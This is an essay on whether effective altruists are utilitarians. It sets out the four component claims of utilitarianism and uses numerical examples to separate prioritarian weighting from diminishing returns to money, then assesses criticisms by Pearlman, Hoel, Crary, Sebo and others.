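# Effective Altruism, Utilitarianism and Extra Weight for the Worst Off

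## What utilitarianism claims, and what it takes to deny it

Effective altruism is the project, and the movement around it, of using evidence and reason to benefit others as much as possible with given resources. The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading figure in the movement, defines it in nearly those words, which the journalist Jesse Singal quotes in *Some Criticisms Of Effective Altruism Are Silly And Far Too Hypothetical*. Many members give away a tenth of their income or more, and some choose a career for the good it does. Peter Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, puts their number in the tens of thousands and credits them with directing $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives. Singer's 1972 essay about a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond helped inspire the movement's founders.

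Utilitarianism is older and more general than effective altruism. It is a theory of right and wrong that goes back to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. It holds that the right act is the one whose outcome has the greatest total well-being, with everyone's counted equally. A person's well-being is how well their life goes for them.

Effective altruism and utilitarianism sound alike, but many effective altruists insist that they are different. In the 2022 interview *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* on Conversations with Tyler, MacAskill told the economist Tyler Cowen that he was "neither a pluralist nor a utilitarian". Singal, who gives part of his newsletter's profit to the charity evaluator GiveWell, likewise sees no need to become a "utilitarian fundamentalist" first. Critics are not persuaded. *The Lessons of Effective Altruism*, a scholarly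 discussion of books by Singer and MacAskill, classes both men as utilitarians who are trying to attract a broad range of supporters. Erik Hoel, in *Why I am not an effective altruist*, treats the whole movement as an outgrowth of utilitarianism. Sebo (2023) takes a middle position, that on common interpretations effective altruism and utilitarianism partly overlap, and many people belong to both camps. To see who is right, we need to know what a person must reject in order not to be a utilitarian.

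### Four claims and a table of numbers

Philosophers usually divide utilitarianism into four claims, paraphrased here from the online textbook *Introduction to Utilitarianism*. The first, consequentialism, is that only the value of outcomes determines which acts are right. The second, welfarism, is that the value of an outcome depends only on people's well-being in it. The third, impartiality, is that it makes no difference whose well-being is at stake. The fourth, which the textbook calls aggregationism, is that one outcome is better than another if the unweighted sum of well-being in it is greater.

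Stating these claims exactly takes numbers. In the set-up of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), each person has a number in each outcome for how well his or her whole life goes. The numbers allow comparisons between people, and they allow comparisons of differences too, so that a rise from 3 to 4 in one life is as large a gain as a rise from 7 to 8 in another. If wᵢ(x) is the number of person i in outcome x, and there are n people, the utilitarian score of x is

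w₁(x) + w₂(x) + … + wₙ(x).

No instrument can measure such numbers. They are an idealisation, but utilitarians need them, because gains to different people cannot be added without a common scale. Hoel would object at this point, because he thinks goods and evils are only partially ordered, meaning that some pairs cannot be compared at all. Anyone who agrees with him has rejected utilitarianism before the question of weights comes up.

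Suppose that the numbers exist, and that someone can bring about any one of five outcomes for Ann, Ben and Cal.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cal | Sum | Another fact about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 | none |
| B | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 | a fine painting burns in a vault that nobody would ever have opened |
| C | 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 | none |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | none |
| E | 9 | 5 | 2 | 16 | reaching it takes a lie |

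Under welfarism, A and B are equally good because each person fares exactly as well in both. The loss of the painting does not make B any worse. Someone who thinks that beauty has value even when no one enjoys it will say that A is better, and so rejects welfarism.

Welfarism alone doesn't settle how A compares with C, because Ann and Cal have traded places. Impartiality implies that the two are equally good, since both have the welfare levels 8, 4 and 3 and it doesn't matter who has which. Ann's mother might well prefer A. If she thinks A is actually better, rather than just wishing for it, she rejects impartiality.

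Neither claim has anything to tell us about A against D, where the pattern itself differs. Here the utilitarian adds up, finds 15 on both sides and calls it a tie. People who give extra weight to the worst off disagree. On their view, prioritarianism, a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is, so the points that Ben and Cal gain in D are worth more than the points that Ann loses. An egalitarian, who thinks it in itself bad for some people to be worse off than others, will also favour D, for a different reason. Both can accept welfarism and impartiality as defined here, since they look only at levels of well-being and pay no attention to names. (Some utilitarians write more into impartiality, so that a given amount of well-being has the same value whoever gets it. That definition excludes prioritarianism from the start, and it makes a disagreement over levels look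 like favouritism.)

Consequentialism enters only with E. The sum makes E the best of the five outcomes, but it takes consequentialism to conclude that bringing about E is the right thing to do, even if it takes a lie. Someone can agree that E is best and still refuse to tell the lie because they think morality contains constraints, which bar certain acts even when those acts would have the best outcome. Or suppose that Cal is the one who has to choose. E leaves him at 2, where A would have left him at 3. Someone who believes in options, which are permissions not to do what is best, for instance because it demands too great a sacrifice from the agent, will say that Cal may decline to bring about E.

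Utilitarianism is all four claims together, so anyone who rejects one of them rejects the theory. People who reject it can therefore disagree with it to very different degrees. Someone who objects to the lie may still agree with the utilitarian about which of any two outcomes is better, and may spend a charitable budget exactly as a utilitarian would. A prioritarian may be a thoroughgoing consequentialist and tell the lie whenever enough good to the worst off depends on it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, extra weight for the worse off is a claim about which outcomes are better, and people who accept it may or may not add constraints.

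The four claims also overlap. Anyone who ranks outcomes by the plain sum of well-being already accepts welfarism and impartiality, because the sum counts only well-being and doesn't depend on whose it is. Utilitarianism can therefore be stated as two claims, consequentialism and ranking by the sum. Ranking by the sum combines two ideas that can be rejected separately. The first is aggregation, which means adding up benefits and losses across people, so that many small benefits can together outweigh one large loss. The second is that every unit of well-being counts the same. Prioritarians reject the second idea but, in the usual version of their view, keep the first.

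Some common reasons people give for not being utilitarians are compatible with all of these claims. For example, people say that nobody could live by calculating consequences all day, that promises and honesty matter, or that there is more to a good life than pleasure, and utilitarians can agree. Most utilitarians advise people to follow ordinary moral rules, since case-by-case calculation is slow and error-prone, but they still judge both rules and acts by whether they produce the greatest sum of well-being. Classical utilitarianism, one version of the theory, adds that well-being consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience, and that creating extra happy people makes the world better in the same way as helping people who already exist.

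MacAskill withholds full belief in utilitarianism without calling any of its four claims false. He told Cowen that utilitarianism is the view he is most inclined to argue for in seminar rooms, because he finds it underappreciated there, but that one should have some belief in a variety of moral views and act on a compromise between them. Someone can easily doubt utilitarianism as a whole while thinking each part of it is probably true. For example, a person who is 70 per cent confident in consequentialism and 70 per cent confident in the plain sum, and who regards the two questions as independent, has a confidence in utilitarianism of 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent.

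### Money and well-being

For people who give to the poor, the most important way to depart from utilitarianism is to give extra weight to the worst off, which is easy to mistake for something utilitarians already believe. Utilitarians add up well-being, and money is only one means to it. *The problem(s) with utilitarianism* (Smith, 2026) states the standard argument plainly. Elon Musk would not notice losing a billion dollars, but the same money split among 10,000 working-class people would give each of them $100,000 and change their lives. The transfer raises total well-being, so utilitarianism is, in Smith's phrase, "the foundation of redistribution". In this argument, the poor get the money because a dollar raises their well-being more, and the fact that they are worse off has no weight of its own.

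The size of this effect depends on how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. A common simple assumption is that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount, say one point. On this scale, a person who lives on 1,000 dollars a year has 10.0 points and a person who lives on 50,000 has 15.6. The value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to income, so it adds 50 times as much well-being for the poorer person. The ratio is a little smaller for larger sums. A gift of 1,000 dollars doubles the poorer person's income and adds one point, while the same gift adds about 0.029 of a point for the richer person, a thirty-fifth as much. Raising the richer person's well-being by one point would take 50,000 dollars.

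A utilitarian with 1,000 dollars to give away therefore gives it to the poorer person, and needs no special concern for the worst off to do so. Testing for that concern requires holding the gain in well-being fixed. Suppose the choice is between giving 1,000 dollars to the poorer person and 50,000 to the richer. Each gift adds one point, so if the cost of the gifts doesn't matter, the utilitarian has no preference, while the prioritarian prefers the gift to the poorer person. Or suppose a tax takes 25,000 dollars from the richer person, halving their income, and delivers 1,000 to the poorer person, doubling theirs, with the other 24,000 lost on the way. The richer person loses one point and the poorer person gains one. The utilitarian is indifferent to this tax, but the prioritarian considers it an improvement.

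Suppose, for illustration, that each point counts double when it goes to the poorer person. Half a point for the poorer person then does as much moral good as a whole point for the richer. Half a doubling of 1,000 dollars is 414 dollars, so 414 dollars to the poorer person now balances 50,000 to the richer. A single dollar does 100 times as much moral good when it goes to the poorer person, because it adds 50 times as much well-being and that well-being counts double.

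The 50 is an empirical guess about how income turns into well-being, and evidence could show it to be wrong. The 2 is a moral judgement, so surveys of income and happiness can't confirm or refute it. Derek Parfit, the philosopher whose 1991 lecture brought prioritarianism to wide attention, expressed it as the idea that well-being itself has "diminishing marginal moral importance". Some people defend extra weight for the worst off by pointing out that a dollar means more to a beggar than to a banker. Every utilitarian would agree with that, but it supports only the 50.

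The two effects can also work in opposite directions. Suppose the person on 1,000 dollars has an illness that money does little to relieve, so doubling their income adds only a hundredth of a point. A dollar then adds half as much well-being for this person as for the one on 50,000. The utilitarian gives it to the richer, healthier person. With a weight of two on the sick person's well-being the options tie, and with any greater weight the dollar goes to the sick person. Smith had this kind of gap in mind when he listed the distribution of well-being as a separate problem for utilitarians, because the greatest total does not depend on who ends up happy and who ends up miserable.

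### Three ways for a denial to be inconsistent

Critics who say that an effective altruist cannot consistently deny being a utilitarian may mean any of three things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

They may mean that the person's stated beliefs contradict each other. This charge is the simplest to check, and it seldom succeeds, because one sincere exception to any of the four claims answers it. Cowen made a similar charge against MacAskill, arguing that a mixture of moral views is just pluralism, the view that there are many separate sources of moral reasons. MacAskill replied that a pluralist thinks the moral truth is itself complicated, while he thinks it may be simple and is unsure what it is. Cowen was right that the two positions are much alike in practice, as MacAskill granted, but MacAskill didn't contradict himself.

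A subtler charge is that a principle the person accepts entails a claim they reject. Suppose someone believes that benefits of equal size matter equally and add up, and also judges D in the table better than A. In the move from A to D, Ann loses three points, Ben gains one and Cal gains two. By the principle, the gains exactly cancel the loss, and nobody else is affected, so D cannot be better. The person has to give up one of the two beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which. A utilitarian would advise dropping the judgement about D, and a prioritarian would advise dropping the principle. Hoel's complaint about effective altruism is of this kind. He argues that its reasoning, applied consistently, approves of a surgeon who murders one healthy stranger to save five patients with the organs, and that its adherents must either accept such conclusions or dilute the theory until it no longer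 implies them. But diluting the theory does answer a charge of inconsistency, because adding a constraint against murder is one way of rejecting consequentialism. Hoel objects to the diluted version for a different reason, which is that it has too little content for anyone to disagree with.

The remaining charge is that the person's conduct makes sense only on the view he or she disowns. Alice Crary offers roughly this sort of evidence in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*. She observes that effective altruists tend to judge particular actions by the well-being they produce, and that some of them measure it in quality-adjusted life years, where one unit is a year of life in perfect health. A donor who ranks health programmes only by such years per dollar treats a year as equally valuable whoever receives it, as a plain sum of well-being would require.

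The word "only" is the difficulty, because a prioritarian might rank the same programmes in the same order if the people they serve are about equally badly off. So might someone who adds up benefits when spending a charitable budget but would never lie or kill to increase the total. Gifts to the very poor are even weaker evidence, since almost every view recommends them given a factor of 50. Choices are better evidence when the views recommend different things, such as whether to give a dollar to a sick person it barely helps or to a healthy person it helps twice as much. A donor who claims to give heavy extra weight to the worst off but always gives that dollar to the healthy person owes an explanation.

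## The view that effective altruism is utilitarianism under another name

How people use their money is ambiguous evidence of whether they are utilitarians, so the better arguments for calling effective altruists utilitarians start from what they say they believe. Savannah Pearlman, then a doctoral student in philosophy at Indiana University, makes the plainest of these arguments in *Is Effective Altruism Inherently Utilitarian?* (Blog of the APA, 2021). The debate had begun in 2015, when John Gray and Amia Srinivasan reviewed books by Singer and MacAskill and revived an objection that the philosopher Bernard Williams had raised against utilitarianism in the 1970s. Williams complained that someone who must always serve the greatest total has to treat even his deepest projects and attachments as means to it. McMahan (2016), in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, answered that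 refuting utilitarianism does not damage effective altruism, which doesn't need it. Pearlman tries to show that effective altruism does need utilitarianism.

### Shared commitments

Pearlman calls effective altruism "inherently" utilitarian, meaning that the movement would not exist without the tenets of utilitarianism. Pearlman lists these as consequentialism, impartiality and hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. The post compares them with MacAskill's list of the movement's core commitments: maximising the good, following science, welfarism and impartiality. Impartiality is on both lists. Pearlman takes welfarism to be hedonism repackaged, and finds consequentialism in the aim of maximising the good. MacAskill had pointed out that effective altruists don't claim that people must always sacrifice their own interests, or that any means is acceptable if it does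 the most good. Pearlman grants both points, and concludes that the two views are distinct but so closely linked that critics may fairly use objections to one against the other.

Of the listed tenets, only impartiality really matches utilitarianism. Welfarism is a much weaker claim than hedonism, which belongs only to the classical version of utilitarianism. Maximising the good is weaker than consequentialism, because a person can try to do as much good as possible within limits he accepts for other reasons. The list also leaves out the unweighted sum, which separates utilitarians from prioritarians. Pearlman explains "effective" as "aiding the greatest number of people or those in the severest of circumstance". Those aims conflict whenever a few people are in much worse trouble than the many, and someone who then chooses the few may well be giving extra weight to the worst off.

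Even if the match were perfect as far as it went, it would follow only that the movement needs some parts of utilitarianism, not all of them. Prioritarians also accept welfarism and impartiality, so the same reasoning would make the movement inherently prioritarian. A commenter on Pearlman's post separated three utilitarian beliefs: that no act is off limits if it produces the most good, that morality can demand any sacrifice that would do more good elsewhere, and that whatever a person sets aside for helping others should go where it helps most. The commenter argued that effective altruists need only the third, while most of the familiar objections attack the first two. Another reader compared Pearlman's conclusion to complaining that a neighbour's cat barks too loudly, on the ground that cats resemble dogs.

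So each objection needs checking separately. Williams's objection is about how much morality can require of a person, and effective altruists as a group make no claim about that. McMahan adds that the objection proves too much even against people who do make such a claim, because if having a life of one's own could excuse someone from saving a stranger, it should also excuse them from other equally burdensome moral demands.

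Pearlman's best evidence is a comparison between charities. MacAskill reports that some do a hundred times as much good as others. If effective altruists believed only in doing good, they would not object to a donor who picks a less effective charity, since that gift also does some good. But Pearlman writes that they would object, and in most circumstances would call the gift morally wrong. Pearlman concludes that they must believe in an obligation to do the *most* good, and doubts that anything vaguer could persuade people to give away half their income.

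A person can object to ineffective giving without thinking that the donor had to give anything. If two gifts cost the donor the same and one raises well-being a hundred times as much, choosing the other wastes nearly all of the help the donor could have given. People who aren't utilitarians can also make this objection. A prioritarian would prefer the less effective charity only if its recipients were so much worse off that a unit of well-being counted more than a hundred times as much for them as for the other charity's recipients.

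### Dilute or swallow

Hoel argues from the movement's origins and from where its reasoning leads. Set out as premises and conclusion, his argument is roughly this:

1. Effective altruists take their core principle, to bring about the most good for the most people, from utilitarianism.
2. Anyone who follows the principle consistently must approve of monstrous things, and must do so in ordinary choices as well as in far-fetched cases.
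3. Effective altruists must therefore swallow those conclusions or dilute the principle with rules from elsewhere.
4. Those who swallow them will convince nobody, and deserve to convince nobody.
5. Those who dilute the principle end up with advice, such as to make the world better for people, that almost everyone already accepts.
6. So effective altruism is either repugnant or has nothing of its own to teach.

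The argument depends mainly on its premise about monstrous conclusions. Hoel reaches these conclusions through what he calls arbitrage, which means repeatedly moving resources to wherever they do more good. Five dollars for the local opera could go towards saving a life in Bengal, so the opera loses its claim to the money. By the same reasoning, so do the museum and the local homeless shelter. The national parks go next, because the pleasure of a few hikers counts for less than all the lives that farms and apartment blocks could support on the same land. Eventually the earth is full of people whose lives are barely worth living, an outcome that Parfit named the repugnant conclusion.

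These steps don't all rest on the same premises. To move the five dollars, a donor only has to think that a life matters more than an evening at the opera and that distance is irrelevant. Building over the parks requires also believing that creating new people is as good as helping existing ones. The surgeon who kills one stranger for his organs is right only if there are no constraints. Hoel also mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains more from eating people than they lose by being eaten. Siding with the monster requires rejecting constraints and, if the monster is already very well off, extra weight for the worse off. People who stop partway can therefore point to the premise they reject, which no earlier step required.

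Another of Hoel's examples, the choice between sparing a little girl a shark attack and sparing an enormous number of people a hiccup, depends on aggregation. If the badness of a hiccup and of the attack are positive numbers *h* and *s* on one scale, then more than *s/h* hiccups are together worse than the attack. Hoel replies that the two evils differ in kind and so can't be compared. His objection doesn't need so strong a claim, because a person can rank every outcome and still count any number of hiccups as less bad than one shark attack, much as a dictionary puts every word beginning with *a* before every word beginning with *b*. Ordinary prioritarian weights don't avoid the problem. They multiply *h* and *s* by some factor, so enough hiccups would still be worse than the attack.

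The diluted view is coherent, so Hoel's complaint has to be that the additions are arbitrary. He compares them to epicycles, the small extra circles Ptolemy added to the planets' orbits to make a mistaken astronomy fit what astronomers observed. He says effective altruists add that nobody has to sacrifice their own interests, then that nobody may cause harm, then that nobody may be a fanatic, each time just to escape an embarrassing result.

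An epicycle, meaning a fix added to save a theory, is suspicious when the only reason to accept it is that it makes the theory fit. But the rule against murder has other support, since nearly everyone accepted it before hearing of utilitarianism. The charge of adding epicycles would be fair against someone who began as a utilitarian and added the rule under pressure. As evidence of that history, Hoel points out that MacAskill and other leaders trace their conversion to Singer's essay on the drowning child, but Sebo notes that the essay isn't specifically utilitarian.

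Hoel has a sharper question for people who say they never cause harm, which is whether inaction also causes harm by their own definition. This is a problem for anyone who believes both that letting a person die is as bad as killing and that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Singer's drowning child example doesn't commit anyone to the first belief. Walking past the pond can be gravely wrong without being as bad as murder, and a donor can believe that distance is no excuse for failing to help and that killing is worse than failing to save.

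The charge that effective altruism is empty is weaker. Hoel objects to moving money from the opera and the local shelter to Bengal, so not everybody accepts the principle behind such moves. He does like much of what effective altruists do, and he advises them to keep diluting their utilitarianism until everyone can accept it.

### Crary's charge about how the movement measures value

Crary sets aside the question of whether effective altruists have to be consequentialists. She objects to the idea that there can be a single judgement about how to do the most good. People who make such judgements, she argues, imagine they can survey everyone's interests from nowhere in particular, or from what the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called the "point of view of the universe". She thinks this stance excludes several moral outlooks from the start. Some Kantians hold that moral reflection always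 takes place from somebody's perspective. Some virtue theorists, in a tradition that includes Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, hold that values are part of the world and that only a person with the right sensitivities can recognise them.

Suppose a city owes pensions to its retired street cleaners but could prevent a lot of illness by spending the money on vaccines. A consequentialist who pays the pensions must admit that the outcome is worse, unless some other good effect makes up for the illness. Crary, following Foot, disagrees. She holds that concern for other people's well-being is one end within morality, alongside giving people what they are owed, and that no outside standard makes the city's result morally worse. If she is right, it is confused to treat "the most good" as the final measure of action.

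One response, in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Alice Crary's philosophical institutional critique of EA*, is to make justice part of the good. The writer wonders what it would look like to maximise a weighted sum of justice and benevolence. Crary would presumably ask from what standpoint anyone sets the weights. Still, a person who maximised that sum would have given up welfarism, and therefore utilitarianism.

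Crary's own concessions provide a better answer. She allows that right action sometimes means aiming at other people's well-being, and that people doing this can sensibly speak of good states of affairs. A donor choosing between two malaria programmes needs to assume no more than that. "More good" then means more benefit to the people helped, and the donor can consistently pay his debts before giving. Her argument counts against effective altruists who think the ranking of outcomes settles what is right, but not against those who use it only to decide how to help others.

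Crary is right on one point against McMahan, who described the case for effective altruism as independent of any theoretical commitments. Anyone who compares a benefit to one stranger with a benefit to another, and asks from a neutral position which is greater, has already taken a side in moral philosophy. But prioritarians and egalitarians who rank outcomes take the same side, so the assumption isn't specific to utilitarians. In a later article, *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) calls the movement "utilitarianism-inspired", a claim about its origins that many effective altruists could accept.

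### Whether the denial is public relations

Some critics doubt that the denials are sincere. An Aeon magazine essay about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, said that longtermists who deny being utilitarians are putting on "mostly a smoke-and-mirrors act". It linked to Pearlman's post in support, though Pearlman accuses nobody of insincerity.

The choice of the name "effective altruism" is some circumstantial evidence for this view. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) recounts that the founders spent two months choosing a name, and that "Effective Utilitarian Community" was among the last fifteen candidates. MacAskill later explained that his team was beginning to see the importance of good marketing. The founders may have rejected "Effective Utilitarian Community" because it was accurate but hard to market, or because several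 of them weren't utilitarians.

The suspicion also has a basis in utilitarian theory. Utilitarians judge a public statement, like any other act, by its results. If denying utilitarianism brought in more donors and did no greater harm, a utilitarian ought to deny it. Sidgwick saw that utilitarians might therefore have reason to conceal their theory, an idea philosophers call esoteric morality, and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer defended it in a 2010 paper. A denial from a leader of the movement is thus weak evidence, but it still counts in the leader's favour as long as non-utilitarians are more likely than utilitarians to deny the label. Suppose that a utilitarian leader would deny it 60 per cent of the time and a non-utilitarian leader 95 per cent. Someone who began with even odds should, after hearing the denial, put the chance that the leader is a utilitarian at about 39 per cent.

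Sebo (2023), in *Esoteric Altruism*, asks whether effective altruism needs concealment, but he doesn't claim that the denial of utilitarianism is an example of such concealment. He starts by distinguishing utilitarianism, which is a theory, from effective altruism, which is a practical project. A theory can be true even if nobody should believe it, so utilitarians can accept that people should burn every book by Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick if their principle required it. A practical project that fails whenever people attempt it is not viable.

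Sebo considers three ways effective altruists might have to hide their aim. They might have to pursue it so indirectly that it is no longer visible, like an astronomy club that calls itself a string theory club because string theory lies at the foundation of astronomy. They might have to deceive the public systematically, or deceive themselves. He expects a moderate amount of each and doesn't find it troubling. A footballer doesn't decide each pass by estimating the odds of winning the World Cup, and a parent who sees a child mainly as a means to the greatest good will be a bad parent. Some information, such as details about dangerous pathogens, ought to stay secret. Some moral ideas also need to be communicated carefully, because people could use concern for the far future to excuse certain harm to people alive now. He leaves open whether the movement needs worse kinds of concealment.

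His account of the drawbacks of secrecy counts against the charge that effective altruists hide their utilitarianism for the sake of public relations. Systematic deception takes constant effort, slows a movement's growth and fails once anybody talks. If effective altruists are trying to hide their utilitarianism, they are not succeeding, since Singer is openly a utilitarian, many members say in surveys that they are too, and MacAskill has been open about how much he likes to argue for the theory.

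### The quarrel of 2026

The dispute spread to the general press in 2026, when the US government also began attacking the movement. *Misanthropic Altruism*, an essay that Pirate Wires (2026) reprinted from Compact in July, opens with a parent who loves a daughter's smile more than a stranger's. The writer says effective altruists diagnose this preference as an evolutionary defect because they believe that every sentient being has an equal moral claim on every other. The writer calls the movement "the final flowering of utilitarianism". But equal moral claims are only a strong form of impartiality, which a prioritarian could also accept.

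In September Smith discussed a post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog under the title *Insects Matter More Than People*. The claim that insects matter more than people does go beyond impartiality. It requires thinking that species makes no difference and also accepting aggregation, as utilitarians and most prioritarians do. Smith uses the case mainly against utilitarianism, and the blogger had added a note that the view is a minority one among both utilitarians and effective altruists.

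In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) writes that MacAskill persuaded Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur now in prison, to "earn to give", which meant taking a lucrative job, even with an organisation MacAskill would call immoral, in order to donate more. Torres concludes that for effective altruists only the overall consequences of an act matter. Of the claims in this dispute, this one comes closest to consequentialism. Many people who believe in moral constraints would accept a dull job in finance for the sake of charity, but would refuse one that required them to wrong somebody, however much they could donate.

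Jacob Davis argues in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that effective altruists profess concern for distant strangers but increasingly spend the money on one another, which is nearly the opposite of the July essay's complaint. Defenders say that the public is judging a caricature. Masley (2026) makes this complaint in *3 thoughts on effective altruist comms*, and Olvera (2026) complains in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that people judge the movement "by its loudest minority".

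Some people who like the arithmetic also press others to follow it all the way. Hoel quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, who tells readers uneasy about calculating with lives to "shut up and multiply". Yudkowsky is asking them to accept a method, whatever they call themselves. Singer has more right than most to ask effective altruists to call themselves utilitarians, but he didn't do so when he defended the movement in October. He described effective altruism as the question of how to do the most good possible with the resources we have, which a prioritarian or a believer in moral constraints could ask as readily as a utilitarian. He also wrote that its critics overlook a second question, "what is my responsibility to others?", which is about duty.

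## The view that effective altruists need not be utilitarians

Singer could leave utilitarianism out of his October defence because nobody needs a theory of right and wrong before asking how to do the most good with what they have. MacAskill's 2019 chapter, *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, builds on that idea by defining effective altruism as two linked projects. The first is to use evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, understanding good "tentatively" in "impartial welfarist terms". The second is to use the findings to try to improve the world.

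### What MacAskill's definition leaves open

The phrase about a given unit of resources is important in MacAskill's definition of effective altruism. A donor with 500 dollars to give takes that amount as fixed and asks where it would do the most good. MacAskill deliberately leaves out whether the donor should have set aside 5,000, just as one can define medicine without settling how many hours a doctor has to work.

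MacAskill contrasts effective altruism with utilitarianism in three respects. Effective altruists need not claim that people must always sacrifice their own interests, and they need not accept every means to the best outcome. Pearlman granted both points, and MacAskill reports a strong norm among effective altruists against arguing that the end justifies the means. Third, utilitarians equate the good with the sum of well-being, but an effective altruist can be a prioritarian or an egalitarian, or can value things other than well-being. MacAskill asks only for agreement that people have some reason to promote the good, which other reasons may outweigh, and that improving lives has moral value. He thinks that very many plausible moral views include both ideas.

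"Impartial" and "welfarist" still correspond to two of the four claims that make up utilitarianism, so the word "tentatively" matters a lot. MacAskill offers them as working assumptions, and it isn't obvious how far people can revise them and still be practising effective altruism. He told Conversations with Tyler that one of his favourite inefficient charities is ScotsCare, which dates from the early seventeenth century and helps poor Scots in London. It made more sense when Scots there were poor immigrants. A donor today who carefully studied the evidence to find the cheapest way of helping Scots in London would still not be an effective altruist on MacAskill's definition, because it matters to this donor that the recipients are Scots. Someone who thinks that wilderness has value in itself could more easily be an effective altruist, since MacAskill expressly allows for such values. Impartiality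 therefore seems harder to give up than welfarism, at least as a rule for spending money.

Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, went further on obligation in 2020, saying that the best version of effective altruism "doesn't make any moral demands at all". He worried that the slogan "doing the most good" makes people think they have a duty to devote themselves entirely to whatever helps others most.

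Few advocates keep to that when they speak for themselves. In November 2025 MacAskill told Mounk, in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, that people confuse the movement's basic ideas with "more controversial ideas like utilitarianism". He said that not all giving has to take the effective altruist form, since people may repay a college that educated them or support a cause to show allegiance to it. But he also made a mild moral demand, that wanting to make the world better "should be part of your motivation", above all for people who are middle class or richer in a rich country. *Why Ten Percent?* (Berg 2024) finds that effective altruists are strict about where money should go and relaxed about how much of it people should give, and Berg thinks some of the possible justifications for this are flimsy. If Berg is right, the movement's members have less reason than Todd suggests to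 stay silent about duty. But a duty to give more than ten per cent need not be the utilitarian duty to give until giving more would do no more good.

### Beneficentrism

MacAskill's definition describes an activity, and someone could take part in it out of curiosity. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell supplied the moral belief that would lead a person to take it seriously, which he calls beneficentrism. This is the view that promoting the general good matters greatly, whatever else matters, and should be among the central projects of a person's life. Chappell is sympathetic to utilitarianism and wrote the textbook *Introduction to Utilitarianism* with MacAskill and Darius Meissner. He wanted to separate out the part of the theory that he thinks everyone should accept.

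Utilitarians are beneficentrists who believe that only promoting well-being matters. Other beneficentrists may also believe that they have duties to their children, that people have rights nobody may violate to increase total well-being, or that they may spend some of their income on themselves. None of these beliefs makes preventing malaria less important. Someone who holds them all can still conclude that they should give a tenth of their income to help strangers effectively, as can someone who has never heard of utilitarianism.

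The word "greatly" is vague, but it doesn't have to be precise for international aid. MacAskill told Mounk that money can help the extreme poor 100 or even 1,000 times as much as it can help people in rich countries. He asked listeners to imagine one child from their own community drowning in one pond and a hundred strangers' children drowning in another. He allowed that community ties may give people some extra reason to save the one child. But that reason would have to be enormous to justify letting the hundred drown. A donor who counts a neighbour's child as equal to ten distant children has rejected impartiality but will still save the hundred.

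Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in his Astral Codex Ten post *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions*. He pictures the movement's beliefs as floors of a building. The lowest is a commitment to use a fixed share of one's money or time to help others as effectively as possible. The higher floors include giving ten per cent, focusing on poor countries or animals and, at the top, reducing speculative risks. Refuting a higher belief leaves the lower ones intact. When readers object that utilitarianism gives the wrong answer in exotic cases, Alexander asks whether they give ten per cent to poor people who are not in those cases. This is a good reply to someone who uses the exotic cases as an excuse not to give, but it doesn't help a reader judge whether the higher beliefs are sound.

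Some of the movement's severest critics in philosophy accept its more basic claims. Srinivasan says in her hostile review of MacAskill's book that halfway through reading it she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, a charity he recommends that gives cash to poor households in Kenya and Uganda. Singal, who gives to GiveWell, agrees that this one annual donation should do as much good as possible and that charities should be accountable for results, but he doesn't see how either idea commits him to any view about surgeons or distant planets.

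Moral theories agree on some of what effective altruists recommend, but not all of it. Giving a large sum to a cost-effective health charity is good on nearly any view. People who think that a tiny chance of affecting astronomical numbers of future people outweighs everything owed to people alive now generally argue from consequentialism, though other arguments are possible. Many non-consequentialists hold that people who will exist only if we act in a certain way don't have the same claim on us as people who already exist. A non-utilitarian who gives to a malaria charity therefore needs no further explanation, but if the same person puts a minute reduction in the risk of extinction above saving lives today, it is fair to ask which non-utilitarian belief supports the choice.

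### What prominent effective altruists say about themselves

Todd and MacAskill describe what people may believe and still be effective altruists. Their own beliefs, and those of other leading figures, are a separate matter. In their statements, these figures reject quite different parts of utilitarianism, and some reject none of it.

The clearest rejection of one of the four claims comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and later the foundation Open Philanthropy. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris 2023), an interview for 80,000 Hours, includes nearly forty minutes on what it bills as his "case against 'hardcore utilitarianism'". In the spoken introduction, as transcribed by the podcast directory Podchaser, Wiblin says that Karnofsky rejects impartiality as a core principle of morality, which is enough to make him a non-utilitarian. Wiblin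 also mentions Karnofsky's "non-realist" account of why he tries to help others, meaning roughly that he doesn't think he is responding to moral facts that hold independently of what anyone cares about. That account alone wouldn't make him a non-utilitarian, because a person can deny that there are moral facts and still describe utilitarianism as an exact statement of their own values.

By the time of the interview, Open Philanthropy had recommended around $2 billion in grants for causes that included pandemic control and the treatment of farmed animals. Few people have directed more money to help strangers and other species. Karnofsky's denial may therefore be more about what morality requires of him in the rest of his life than about how to spend a philanthropic budget.

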